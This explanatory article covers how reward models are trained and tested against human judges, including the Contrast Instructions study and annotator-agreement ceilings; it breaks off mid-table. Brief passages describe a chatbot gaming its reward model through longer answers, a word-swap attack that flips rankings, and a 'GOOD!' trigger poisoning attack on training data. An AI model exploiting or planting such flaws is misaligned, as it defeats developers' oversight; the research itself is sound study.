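# Reward models and human judges on perturbed preference benchmarks

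## Reward models, preference tests and human reference scores

A reward model is a program that scores answers to prompts. Developers train it to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, then use it in place of human judges, who could never read all the answers a chatbot writes during training. The technique built around it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is still one of the stages in turning a raw language model into an assistant.

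The better reward models pick the answer that people preferred in about three of four ordinary test pairs. But some of them fall close to chance when researchers alter the pairs in ways that people handle well, so the gap between people and reward models is much larger on the altered tests.

### From people's choices to a score

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, a prompt with two answers, one labelled as preferred (chosen) and the other as not (rejected). In an example from *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), which tests how reward models handle reworded text, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen answer is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected answer lists sharks, whales and dolphins, one more than the prompt asked for.

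Labelers often produce several pairs at once. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early chatbot of this kind, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in the training set yielded many more comparisons. Other projects show two answers side by side and ask for a mark on a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer was preferred, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The chosen answer only has to be preferred to the alternative, and both may be wrong.

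Human labeling is expensive, so some of these labels come from language models instead. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing body of work that uses them this way. Mixing human and model labels is also common. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a family of reward models on 26 million preference pairs. Language models had labeled or filtered most of these pairs, guided by a much smaller set that people had checked.

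The reward model itself usually starts life as a language model. Developers add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single score. (Some benchmarks also test "generative" judges, which are language models that read both answers and write out a verdict. Here "reward model" means the kind that outputs a number, unless the text says otherwise.)

A developer can use the scores to train a chatbot or to select among its answers. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting version. In rejection sampling, the chatbot writes many answers to each prompt (Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more as typical), and the developer trains it further on the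 top-scoring ones. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers and the user sees the one with the highest score, without any further training.

All of these procedures search for high scores, so they will turn up the reward model's mistakes along with its sound judgments. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that in best-of-N, a larger N may make it easier to find answers that exploit errors in the scoring. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept answer lengths much more stable. Reward model errors that look minor on a test can therefore lead to regular behavior in the finished chatbot.

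### The Bradley-Terry formula and the training loss

Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the choices in the data as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss:

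loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives "Dolphin and shark" a score of 2.0 and the list of three animals a score of 1.0. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of σ(1), or about 0.73, that a person prefers the first answer, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the first answer leads by 3 points, the loss is only 0.05, so training on the pair changes the model little.

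The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same results as 2.0 and 1.0. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so a constant added to both scores cancels out, even if that constant varies from prompt to prompt. The loss therefore doesn't directly constrain how an answer's score should change when the prompt changes. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* that standard training teaches a reward model to rank answers but not prompts.

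### Clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5, so clean accuracy doesn't measure how narrowly the model got a pair right.

A reward model's clean accuracy can vary widely with the source of the pairs and labels. RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models, consists largely of curated pairs, such as a correct piece of code and a buggy one. For PPE, described in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues took 16,038 labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, one open model with 70 billion parameters scored 95.1% on RewardBench and 64.2% on PPE's human preference pairs, while one of their own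 models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 93.7% and 70.6%. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on 376 general chat pairs with a clear human winner and reports 74.2% for a proprietary model and 59.6% for a public one. About 75% is therefore a fair estimate of a good reward model's accuracy on real users' choices, but much too low an estimate for RewardBench.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder, unperturbed benchmark and reports that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop may come from a stricter rule that requires the best answer to beat several others at once.

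A high benchmark score may not mean that a reward model works well in practice. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse chatbots after training. Results like this gave researchers a reason to test reward models on altered pairs as well.

### Perturbed accuracy and the two kinds of alteration

Perturbed accuracy is the same share, measured after researchers alter the test items by a stated rule. The correct pick for an altered item depends on whether the rule changes which answer is right.

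A ranking-preserving perturbation should not change which of two answers is better. In the paraphrased version of the ocean question, the prompt becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea." The chosen answer becomes "Shark and dolphin", and the rejected answer still names three animals instead of two. Wu and colleagues require only that the two scores keep their order, not that they stay the same, because few alterations are perfectly neutral. Quotation marks around an answer, for instance, make it a little uglier and might justify a lower score, but adding them to both answers gives neither an advantage.

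A ranking-changing perturbation makes a different answer right. For example, a question about RAM, a computer's working memory, might have one answer that describes RAM and another that describes ROM, memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. If a similar question about ROM replaces it and the answers stay the same, the ROM answer becomes the right one, and a sound reward model must reverse its ranking. Shen and colleagues built their test, Contrast Instructions, from prompts paired in this way. Reward models scored near chance on it, while people were right about 80% of the time.

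Paraphrased prompts reveal whether a reward model is too sensitive to wording, and the RAM and ROM questions reveal whether it is not sensitive enough to the prompt. A model that gave each answer a fixed score regardless of the question would pass any test that only rewords prompts, because its scores could not change. On the RAM and ROM questions, it would favour the same answer both times and so get exactly one of the two right, or 50%. Good results on paraphrases are therefore no evidence that a model's scores depend on the question.

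A model's accuracy can also stay the same while its individual judgments change. If it gets 80 of 100 pairs right both before and after paraphrasing, it may still have changed its answer on 20 of them, ten from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied user preferences, therefore reports the stability of rankings across paraphrased prompts separately from accuracy.

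### Two human yardsticks

A claim that a reward model performs worse than people requires a human score. Papers report two kinds of human score, often under the same name.

Annotator agreement is how often two people who judge the same pair choose the same answer. Measuring it doesn't require a correct label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Human accuracy is how often a person, or a majority of several, picks the answer that the benchmark labels as correct. Human accuracy is the figure to compare with a reward model's accuracy, because both are measured against the same labels.

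Human accuracy can differ widely from the rate at which people agree with each other. Suppose two people each match the label on 80 of 100 pairs, so human accuracy is 80%. They agree on all 100 pairs if they miss the same 20, but on only 60 if they have no misses in common.

The human score also depends on how many people it is based on. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, found that using the most common choice of three labelers instead of a single labeler's choice raised agreement with the researchers' judgments from 72% to 77%. A human score based on three labelers is therefore a higher standard than one based on a single labeler.

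Some papers treat agreement between people as a limit on what a model can achieve. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons between research reports, treats that as a practical upper bound, and judges its own system's 65.68% accuracy against it. Agreement and accuracy measure different things, so using one as a ceiling on the other needs justification. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting both how often people agreed with one another and how often they agreed with the benchmark's automatic labels. Both rates were about 80% in a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 legal pairs.

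How much the distinction matters depends on where the label comes from. When the label is one user's vote, as in the Chatbot Arena pairs, a second person's accuracy against it measures agreement between two people. Human accuracy measures skill when researchers have checked each item against an objective standard, because a person's answer can then be wrong.

### The four cells of a full comparison

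To claim that people cope with an alteration but reward models do not, a paper needs four scores: those of people and of reward models on both the original and the altered test.

| | Unaltered pairs | Altered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | How often can a person recover the label? A low score points to noisy labels or to matters of taste. | Is there still a right answer that people can find? A low score points to damaged items, or to items that are hard for everyone. |
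| **Reward model** | How well does the model predict ordinary human choices? | Does that ability survive the change in wording or meaning? |

The human gap is human accuracy minus reward model accuracy on the same items. The main measure is how much that gap grows from the original pairs (left column) to the altered pairs (right column). A fall in the reward model's accuracy alone proves little, because a clumsy paraphrase may have made the better answer worse, and only human accuracy on the altered pairs can rule that out. A wide gap on the altered pairs alone is also ambiguous, because the model may have been just as far behind people on the original pairs.

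LLMBar, a set of pairs that tests whether a judge notices which answer follows the instructions, comes close to filling all four cells. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that a reward model trained on human choices scored 70.0% on natural pairs and 38.0% on adversarial ones, where the worse answer tends to look more polished. The human figures were 90% and 95%, which puts the gap at 20 points on natural pairs and 57 on adversarial ones. However, the human figures are agreement rates between two of the paper's authors, on 20 natural and 60 adversarial pairs, and the comparison needs human accuracy. The adversarial pairs are also separate items rather than altered copies of the natural ones, and the team kept mainly those that had misled judges based on ChatGPT. It is hard to doubt that the gap is wider on the adversarial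 pairs, but its exact size means little.

Newer evidence for the right-hand column comes from *IsoVRBench* (2026), which compares nine video reward models with people on 45 pairs for each of several alterations. On two alterations that reuse frames, the median reward model scored 39.8% and 47.7%, while people scored 93% and 100%. *IsoVRBench* calls the human figures "agreement" but scores them the same way as the models' answers, so they are human accuracy in the sense used here. People also scored higher than the best reward model on every other alteration, but the difference in one case (84% to 80.5%) is too small to establish with 45 pairs.

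## The Contrast Instructions experiment

The Contrast Instructions test pairs similar prompts, such as the RAM and ROM questions, and swaps their answers. Shen and colleagues, of Johns Hopkins University, the University of Pennsylvania and Tencent's AI Lab, released the test in 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. They report three of the four scores needed for a full comparison, but not how well people do on the unaltered pairs.

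### Building the test items

The team started from four public datasets, each with prompts and several answers ranked by human preference. StackExchange holds questions and answers from the StackExchange forums, WMT holds translations, Twitter holds paraphrases of tweets, and RealSumm holds summaries of news articles. The team split each dataset into training, development and test sets, and built Contrast Instructions from only the test sets.

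Shen and colleagues then searched each dataset for similar prompts using SimCSE, a model that turns text into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar texts getting similar embeddings. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1, and kept pairs of prompts that scored between 0.75 and 0.9. The lower limit makes the two prompts easy to confuse, and the upper limit removes near-duplicates, which would share a right answer. An appendix gives 0.8 to 0.9 as an example of the range, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the limits against the public data and code.

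Each test item consists of two prompts and the answer that people preferred for each. An answer counts as right for its own prompt and wrong for the other, so labelling the item takes no further human work. The program only pairs each answer with the other prompt, without changing any text.

Each answer in an item was the preferred one for its own prompt, so neither is likely to be sloppy. A reward model that has learned to recognise good writing in general therefore gains little from that skill here.

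The published examples vary in difficulty. One StackExchange item pairs a question about the three primary colours in subtractive colour models with the same question about additive models. The answers are cyan, magenta and yellow for the first, and red, green and blue for the second. A judge would need some colour theory to match the answers to the questions, but the first answer contains the word "subtractive", which identifies its question.

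The RealSumm example should be much easier. One article is about Mary Ann Diano, who lost her home when storms hit Staten Island in 2012. The other is about Denise and Glen Higgs, an English couple who had almost given up hope of having a child after cancer treatment left Glen infertile. The articles have little in common beyond lost hope, and a judge can match each summary to its article by the names.

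In the Twitter example, either paraphrase would do for either tweet. Both tweets and both paraphrases are about EJ Manuel being the first quarterback picked in the American football draft. The main clue to which paraphrase belongs to which tweet is that one tweet calls Manuel "my bro" and one paraphrase has "My boy".

### Two scores from one item

Call the prompts x_A and x_B and their own answers y_A and y_B, and write r(x, y) for the reward model's score, as before. Over N items, the two measures are

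response consistency = (1/N) Σ 1[ r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_A, y_B) ]

instruction consistency = (1/N) Σ 1[ r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_B, y_A) ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Response consistency keeps the prompt fixed and compares two answers, which is also what the reward model does in training. Instruction consistency keeps the answer fixed and compares two prompts.

Suppose a reward model gives these scores to the colour questions (the numbers are invented):

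| | "Cyan, magenta, and yellow" | "Red, green, and blue" |
|---|---|---|
| **Subtractive models?** | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| **Additive models?** | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the subtractive question is prompt A, response consistency depends only on the top row. The wrong answer outscores the correct one there, 1.5 to 1.2, so the model fails. Instruction consistency depends only on the left column, where the cyan answer scores 1.2 under its own question and 0.4 under the other, so the model passes.

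Adding 1 to both scores in the bottom row doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, because the constant cancels out, or the response consistency result. But the cyan answer then scores 1.4 under the wrong question and 1.2 under the right one, so the model fails on instruction consistency too. Low instruction consistency can therefore come from a shift that affects every answer to a prompt equally and doesn't change which one the model would pick. For a developer who only wants the best answer to a given prompt, response consistency is the more relevant measure.

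Chance is 50% on both measures. A model that ignores the prompt would also get about 50% on response consistency, as on the RAM and ROM questions, but it would get 0% on instruction consistency, because it would give the answer the same score under both prompts and a tie counts as a failure. A score near 50% on instruction consistency therefore means that the model's scores change with the prompt, but in the wrong direction about half the time.

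### Results for the reward models

The main reward models started from LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The team trained a separate reward model for each dataset with the usual pairwise loss, except for StackExchange, where they used an existing public model from the StackLLaMA project. To save computing power, they trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

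Shen and colleagues report the following percentages. The human gap is the difference between the two rows above it.

| | StackExchange | WMT | Twitter | RealSumm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean accuracy, reward model** | 67.3 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 72.1 | 75.6 |
| **Response consistency, reward model** | 50.1 | 56.4 | 60.1 | 47.7 | 53.6 |
| **Response consistency, people** | 81.0 | 89.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
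| **Human gap** | 30.9 | 32.6 | 22.9 | 30.3 | 29.2 |
| **Instruction consistency, reward model** | 48.2 | 48.4 | 48.5 | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| **Instruction consistency, people** | 82.1 | 84.3 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 81.7 |
| **Human gap** | 33.9 | 35.9 | 32.7 | 26.6 | 32.3 |

The models' instruction consistency was near chance on every dataset, but their response consistency reached 56.4% on translations and 60.1% on tweets. On average, response consistency was about four points higher, as Shen and colleagues had expected from the training loss.

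The RealSumm result is the most surprising. If the Diano and Higgs item is typical, simply counting the names each summary shares with the article would pick the right summary most of the time, yet the reward model got 47.7%. The same model picked the better of two summaries of the same article in 72.1% of clean pairs, so it had learned something about summaries, but it had not learned to match summaries to articles about the same people.

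In a separate experiment, the paper gives the clean accuracy of a LLaMA-7B reward model as 70.9% on WMT and 79.8% on RealSumm, roughly the reverse of the 78.0% and 72.1% in the main results. Two columns may be swapped in one of the tables. The averages are almost the same (75.3% and 75.6%), so the overall comparison doesn't depend on which figures are right.

Training one reward model on all four datasets did not help. The model scored 75.3% on the clean test, 53.0% on response consistency and 48.8% on instruction consistency. The team suggests that the four tasks have too little in common for what the model learns on one to help with another.

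Size made little difference either, within the range tested. Reward models built on three older language models, with 1.5, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, scored between 72% and 74% on the clean test, about 52% on response consistency and 50% to 51% on instruction consistency. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised clean accuracy by about three points and response consistency by less than two points, while instruction consistency fell slightly. But all of these models are small, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward model with 70 billion parameters would have failed in the same way.

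The team's own remedies raised both scores, but left them far below the human ones.

Shen and colleagues also attacked the reward models directly. In the simplest attack, a program swaps words in both answers for similar ones, keeps any change that lowers the preferred answer's score or raises the other's, and stops once the ranking flips. Accuracy fell on all four datasets as the number of changes grew, though larger models were more robust. The team did not report how accurately people judged the altered answers. Word swaps can damage a sentence, so some of the drop may reflect real changes in the answers' quality.

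In another experiment, the researchers altered 1% of the training data by adding "GOOD!" to the start of some answers and labelling those answers as preferred. The attack then succeeded against the LLaMA-7B reward models in 85.5% of test cases, while their clean accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 74.6%. An attacker would need access to the training data, which the researchers consider unlikely in practice. Still, the result shows that clean accuracy can miss a serious fault.

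### Who the people were

The human scores come from three of the paper's authors, although the abstract compares reward models with "average humans". The three judged 100 randomly chosen items without search engines or other tools, and the team counted the majority's choice on each item.

Using authors as judges and taking the majority vote of three probably both raised the human score. Authors know that one answer belongs to the prompt and the other belongs somewhere else, so they can treat the task as matching, whereas an outsider might consider which answer is more helpful. A majority of three also usually beats a single judge. One ordinary labeler might well score lower than this group did.

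The number of judgments behind each percentage is also unclear. The response consistency scores for the four datasets are 81, 89, 83 and 78, all whole numbers, which suggests 100 items per dataset. But the instruction consistency scores are 82.1, 84.3, 81.2 and 79.2, which 100 right-or-wrong items can't produce. Averaging three people's separate scores on 100 items couldn't produce 82.1 either, because the possible averages are a third of a point apart and go from 82.0 to 82.3. The team must have used a different sample or calculation for these figures.

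With 100 items, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is small compared with the average gap of around 30 points. That margin would matter for finer comparisons, such as whether people really do better on translations than on tweets.

The lack of a human score on the clean test is a bigger problem, because without one nobody can calculate how much the gap between humans and reward models grew from the clean test to the altered one. The appendix prints the human response consistency scores directly below the clean results, so a reader could easily mistake them for clean scores.

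We can still show that the average gap between people and reward models grew. The reward models averaged 75.6% on the clean pairs, so even people who got every pair right would have led by only 24.4 points. On Contrast Instructions, people led by 29.2 points on response consistency and 32.3 on instruction consistency. If the human scores are about right, the average gap must have widened by at least 5 to 8 points. The real increase is probably much larger, since people rarely get near 100% on preference labels. This argument doesn't work for every dataset. On StackExchange, a perfect human score on the clean pairs would put the gap at 32.7 points, more than the 30.9 points for response consistency.

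### Whether the automatic labels are right

If informed people disagree with about one label in five, some of the labels may be wrong. A program generated them by assuming that an answer to one prompt is wrong for a similar prompt. That assumption fails for the tweets about EJ Manuel, and it could easily fail on a forum where one good reply answers two related questions. If a fifth of the labels were wrong or arbitrary, the best possible score would be about 80%.

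The other possibility is that the labels are mostly sound and the annotators lacked knowledge. Someone who doesn't read German will struggle to choose between two English translations of a German sentence, and few people can answer technical questions from every Stack Exchange forum.

The 2023 preprint does not settle the question, but Shen and colleagues added a check to the conference version. They let annotators use search engines and tools such as Google Translate, and measured the scores again. They also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest language model at the time, on the items.

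| | StackExchange | WMT | Twitter | RealSumm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Response consistency** | | | | | |
| People without tools | 81.0 | 89.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
| People with tools | 93.2 | 99.4 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4 | 91.2 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| **Instruction consistency** | | | | | |
| People without tools | 82.1 | 84.3 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 81.7 |
| People with tools | 92.3 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 95.4 | 96.1 |
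| GPT-4 | 91.8 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 96.2 | 96.0 |

People with tools agreed with about 96% of the labels, so bad labels can't explain most of the errors at 80% accuracy. Agreement is lowest on StackExchange, at 92% to 93%, which fits the idea that one forum answer sometimes works for two questions.

The gains on RealSumm and Twitter are harder to explain. A search engine should help with technical questions, and a translation program with German. A RealSumm prompt contains the whole article, so matching two summaries to it takes no outside knowledge, yet human response consistency rose from 78.0% to 96.5%. People may have worked more carefully in the second round or seen some of the items before. In either case, the first-round scores probably understate what a patient reader can do without tools.

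The unaided scores are still the better comparison for a reward model, which can't look anything up either. The scores with tools are mainly a check on the labels. Using them for the comparison would widen the average gap to 43 points on response consistency and 47 on instruction consistency.

GPT-4, which was available at the time, did the task about as well as people with tools. It was far larger than LLaMA-7B and also had an easier job. It saw two combinations of prompt and answer together and was asked which one people would prefer, whereas a reward model scores each combination separately without seeing the alternative. The near-chance results therefore apply to small reward models with standard training, and many generative judges might have passed.

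### Newer reward models

No one appears to have published a rerun of Contrast Instructions on reward models from 2025 or 2026. Two papers from 2026 test similar abilities in newer models, one by changing the prompt and the other by changing the answer.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies reward models used to pick training data from a large pool of prompts and answers. Seven reward models scored each answer under its own prompt and under four other prompts chosen at random. Depending on the model, 88% to 99% of answers scored highest under their own prompt, where chance is 20%. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 99%. Beating four wrong prompts at once is harder than beating one, so these models would do at least as well on instruction consistency with random prompts.

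To test whether some prompts attract higher scores whatever the answer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced each answer with the same polite, empty reply. The original prompt then ranked first only 19% to 21% of the time, so the high figures must come from the match between prompt and answer.

This test is much easier than Contrast Instructions because a random prompt is usually about something else. But the models also did well on a test closer to Contrast Instructions, in which a language model wrote three related prompts that asked for something different. The reported scores were 94% to 97%, where chance is 25%. These are far above the 2023 score of 49.4%, though the items differ too much for a direct comparison.

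Newer models do less well at picking the right answer for a prompt than at picking the right prompt for an answer. In *RMGAP*, language models write four answers to one prompt, each in a different style. A language model then writes, for each answer, a new prompt that only that answer fits. For a question about armed robbery, one new prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, picked the fitting answer over another in 69.97% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The same model had ranked the right prompt first for 99% of answers in the *Poolwise* test.

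The four answers in an *RMGAP* item all address the same task, so the reward model has to distinguish them by the kind of answer the user wants. The labels depend largely on language models' judgments, so some of the errors may be disagreements about style, although the team inspected a random 20% of the items by hand. Still, the two results together suggest that newer reward models can usually identify an answer that belongs to a different question, but are much less reliable when both answers are on topic and only one suits the request.

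## What annotator agreement says about the best possible score

People who judge the same two answers often disagree, so even a perfect reward model would contradict some of the labels in a preference benchmark. The highest score a model could reach is usually above the rate at which people agree with one another, though papers often treat the two as equal. The highest possible score also depends on why people disagree and how many votes went into each label.

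### Measures of agreement

Annotator agreement, also called raw agreement, is the share of pairs on which two people choose the same answer. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree on about 50% of pairs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each picked at random but kept their overall share of each label. If both pick the left-hand answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.5, and 73% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

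Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If two people check answers for safety and each marks 90% as safe, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, discusses such label imbalance and recommends reporting confidence intervals.

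Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two people. Suppose three people judge ten pairs, agree on six and split 2–1 on the other four. In a 2–1 split, only one of the three pairings of judges agrees. Average agreement is therefore (6 + 4 × 1/3) / 10, or 73%, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.47 if both labels are equally common. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works when some votes are missing.

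Leave-one-out accuracy is how often one person's vote matches the majority of the others. If four people vote A, A, A and B, each A voter matches the majority of the other three and the B voter does not, so accuracy on that item is 75%. Including a person's own vote in the majority would inflate the score, because that vote would be partly compared with itself.

Majority voting can produce better labels than the individual voters would. If three people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time. Their majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

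### The ceiling under a simple noise model

Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each person independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

A perfect model always picks the right answer, so it matches one person's label whenever that person is right, which happens 1 − e of the time. Solving the first equation for 1 − e gives

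ceiling = 1 − e = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which implies an error rate e of about 0.16 and a best possible score of about 84%. A second labeler would match only 73% of the labels, because their own mistakes add to the mistakes already in the labels.

The ceiling is higher still if the label is the majority vote of three people. The majority is right with probability (1 − e)³ + 3(1 − e)²e, which is 93% in this example.

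| Agreement between two people | Perfect model against one person's label | Perfect model against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 65% | 77% | 87% |
| 73% | 84% | 93% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% |

Automatic judges sometimes match people more often than people match each other. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked five experts to rank research reports written by AI systems. When the comparison covered only a strong system and a weak one, two experts agreed on 73.1% of pairs, but an automatic scoring method matched the experts on 83.7%. The formula gives a ceiling of 84% for that level of agreement between experts. However, the experts could declare ties, which the formula doesn't allow for, so the two figures may be close by coincidence.

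Scoring a judge against a majority label instead of one person's label can change how good it looks. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people rated 168 images, and pairs of them gave the same rating 57.6% of the time on average. An automated judge matched the majority rating 67.9% of the time. Measured against each person separately, the judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58, close to the human average of 0.53, so much of its apparent lead probably comes from the majority label.

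### Toss-ups and shared mistakes

The simple model assumes that every pair has a right answer and that all pairs are equally hard. Real benchmarks also contain pairs on which people differ in taste. On those pairs, a reward model can do no better than predict the more popular answer.

If a share p of people prefer answer A, two randomly chosen people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model that always picks the more popular answer matches a random person with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If p is 0.8, people agree 68% of the time and the model scores 80%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) uses the same formula for the exact limit on predicting a single label.

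The best possible model score in this calculation is never lower than the agreement rate. The two are equal only when people are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. For example, if people are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, they agree 73% of the time, and no model can score above 73%. Majority voting wouldn't raise this limit, because the majority choice on an evenly split pair is random.

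If annotators agree 73% of the time, the best possible score is between 73% and 84% against single labels, and between 73% and 93% against the majority vote of three annotators. The lower limit is the agreement rate itself, and the upper limit depends on the noise model.

Narrowing the range of estimates for the lowest possible error rate takes many votes per item. Inoshita tried several estimation methods on a set of emotion labels with about 3.4 votes per text. One method gave a lowest possible error rate of 26% and another gave 39%, so the same classifier could look far from its limit or already at it.

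People can also agree on the wrong answer. Suppose everyone mislabels the same one pair in ten and people err independently on the rest, with overall agreement again at 73%. A model that always chose the correct answer would match a single label 73% of the time, while a model that copied the shared mistakes and was correct on the other pairs would reach 83%. The ceiling applies to predicting labels, and a model can approach it by learning people's errors.

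### One annotator on Contrast Instructions

The same formulas can also be used to estimate each judge's accuracy from the accuracy of a majority vote. On Contrast Instructions, the majority vote of three people averaged 82.8% on response consistency. If the three judges erred independently, each must have been right about 74% of the time, since that would make their majority vote right about 83% of the time.

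The reward models averaged 53.6%, so the gap between them and humans falls from 29 points to about 20 when the human score is estimated for one person instead of a majority. On instruction consistency, the majority score of 81.7% corresponds to about 73% for one person, and the gap falls from 32 points to 23. The largest proportional drop is on the Twitter data, where the gap in response consistency falls from 23 points to 14.

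Assuming that judges make errors independently gives the lowest estimate of a single judge's accuracy, unless judges tend to avoid each other's mistakes. If all three judges missed exactly the same items, voting would change nothing and one person would also score 82.8%. One person's true accuracy is therefore probably between 74% and 83%, and the gap between 20 and 29 points.

Scores rose to about 96% when Shen and colleagues allowed search engines and translation tools, which suggests that at least some errors came from missing knowledge and clustered on the same items. For example, if none of the three judges can read a German sentence, a majority vote among them is no more accurate than one guess. Such clustering would put a single judge's score nearer to 83% than to 74%.

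Even the smaller gap of 20 points is large, but it may not be wider than the gap on clean pairs, which could be as much as 24.4 points. Showing that the gap grew for a single judge requires estimating how well one person would do on the clean pairs.

### Two published ceilings

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the 71.4% agreement among its experts as an upper bound and concludes that its system's remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs.

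That conclusion depends on an assumption the paper doesn't test. Each label is the majority vote of three experts from a pool of 16. If the experts' errors are independent, 71.4% agreement implies that one expert is right 83% of the time and a majority of three is right 92% of the time. The system, which scored 65.68%, would then be 26 points below the best possible score. The paper's figure is correct only if the experts always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest.

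Three votes per pair can't show whether split votes are mistakes or toss-ups. With two possible answers, the votes are either 3–0 or 2–1, so the share of unanimous pairs follows directly from the agreement rate and adds no information.

For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited two groups of five professional designers to compare graphic designs by four image generators. The designers compared them on nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony. Each pair received five votes, which split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

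*TASTE* reports a leave-one-out ceiling of 74.1%, which it describes as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. But its formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so it includes the designer's own vote. For a 3–2 split, the formula gives 60%, but the correct figure is 30% if a tie counts as half right. Without their own votes, the three majority designers each face a 2–2 tie, and the two minority designers each face a 3–1 vote the other way.

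Repeating the calculation for all pairs lowers the leave-one-out accuracy from 74% to 60%. A small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the data scored 61.1%. By their reckoning, it was 13 points short of a typical designer, but it actually did about as well as one. (The comparison is approximate, since the model's target was the majority of all five designers.)

A model can be more accurate than one designer. *TASTE* gives a second limit, 76.7%, which assumes that a model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues warn that a score above 78% probably means that test data leaked into training or that the labels are misaligned.

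The votes suggest the limit could be higher. On average, two designers agreed on 57.6% of pairs, which under the simple noise model means each designer is right about 69.5% of the time. The table compares the actual vote splits with those that the two explanations of disagreement would produce.

| Vote split | Actual share | Independent errors | Unanimous pairs and toss-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 16% | 20% |
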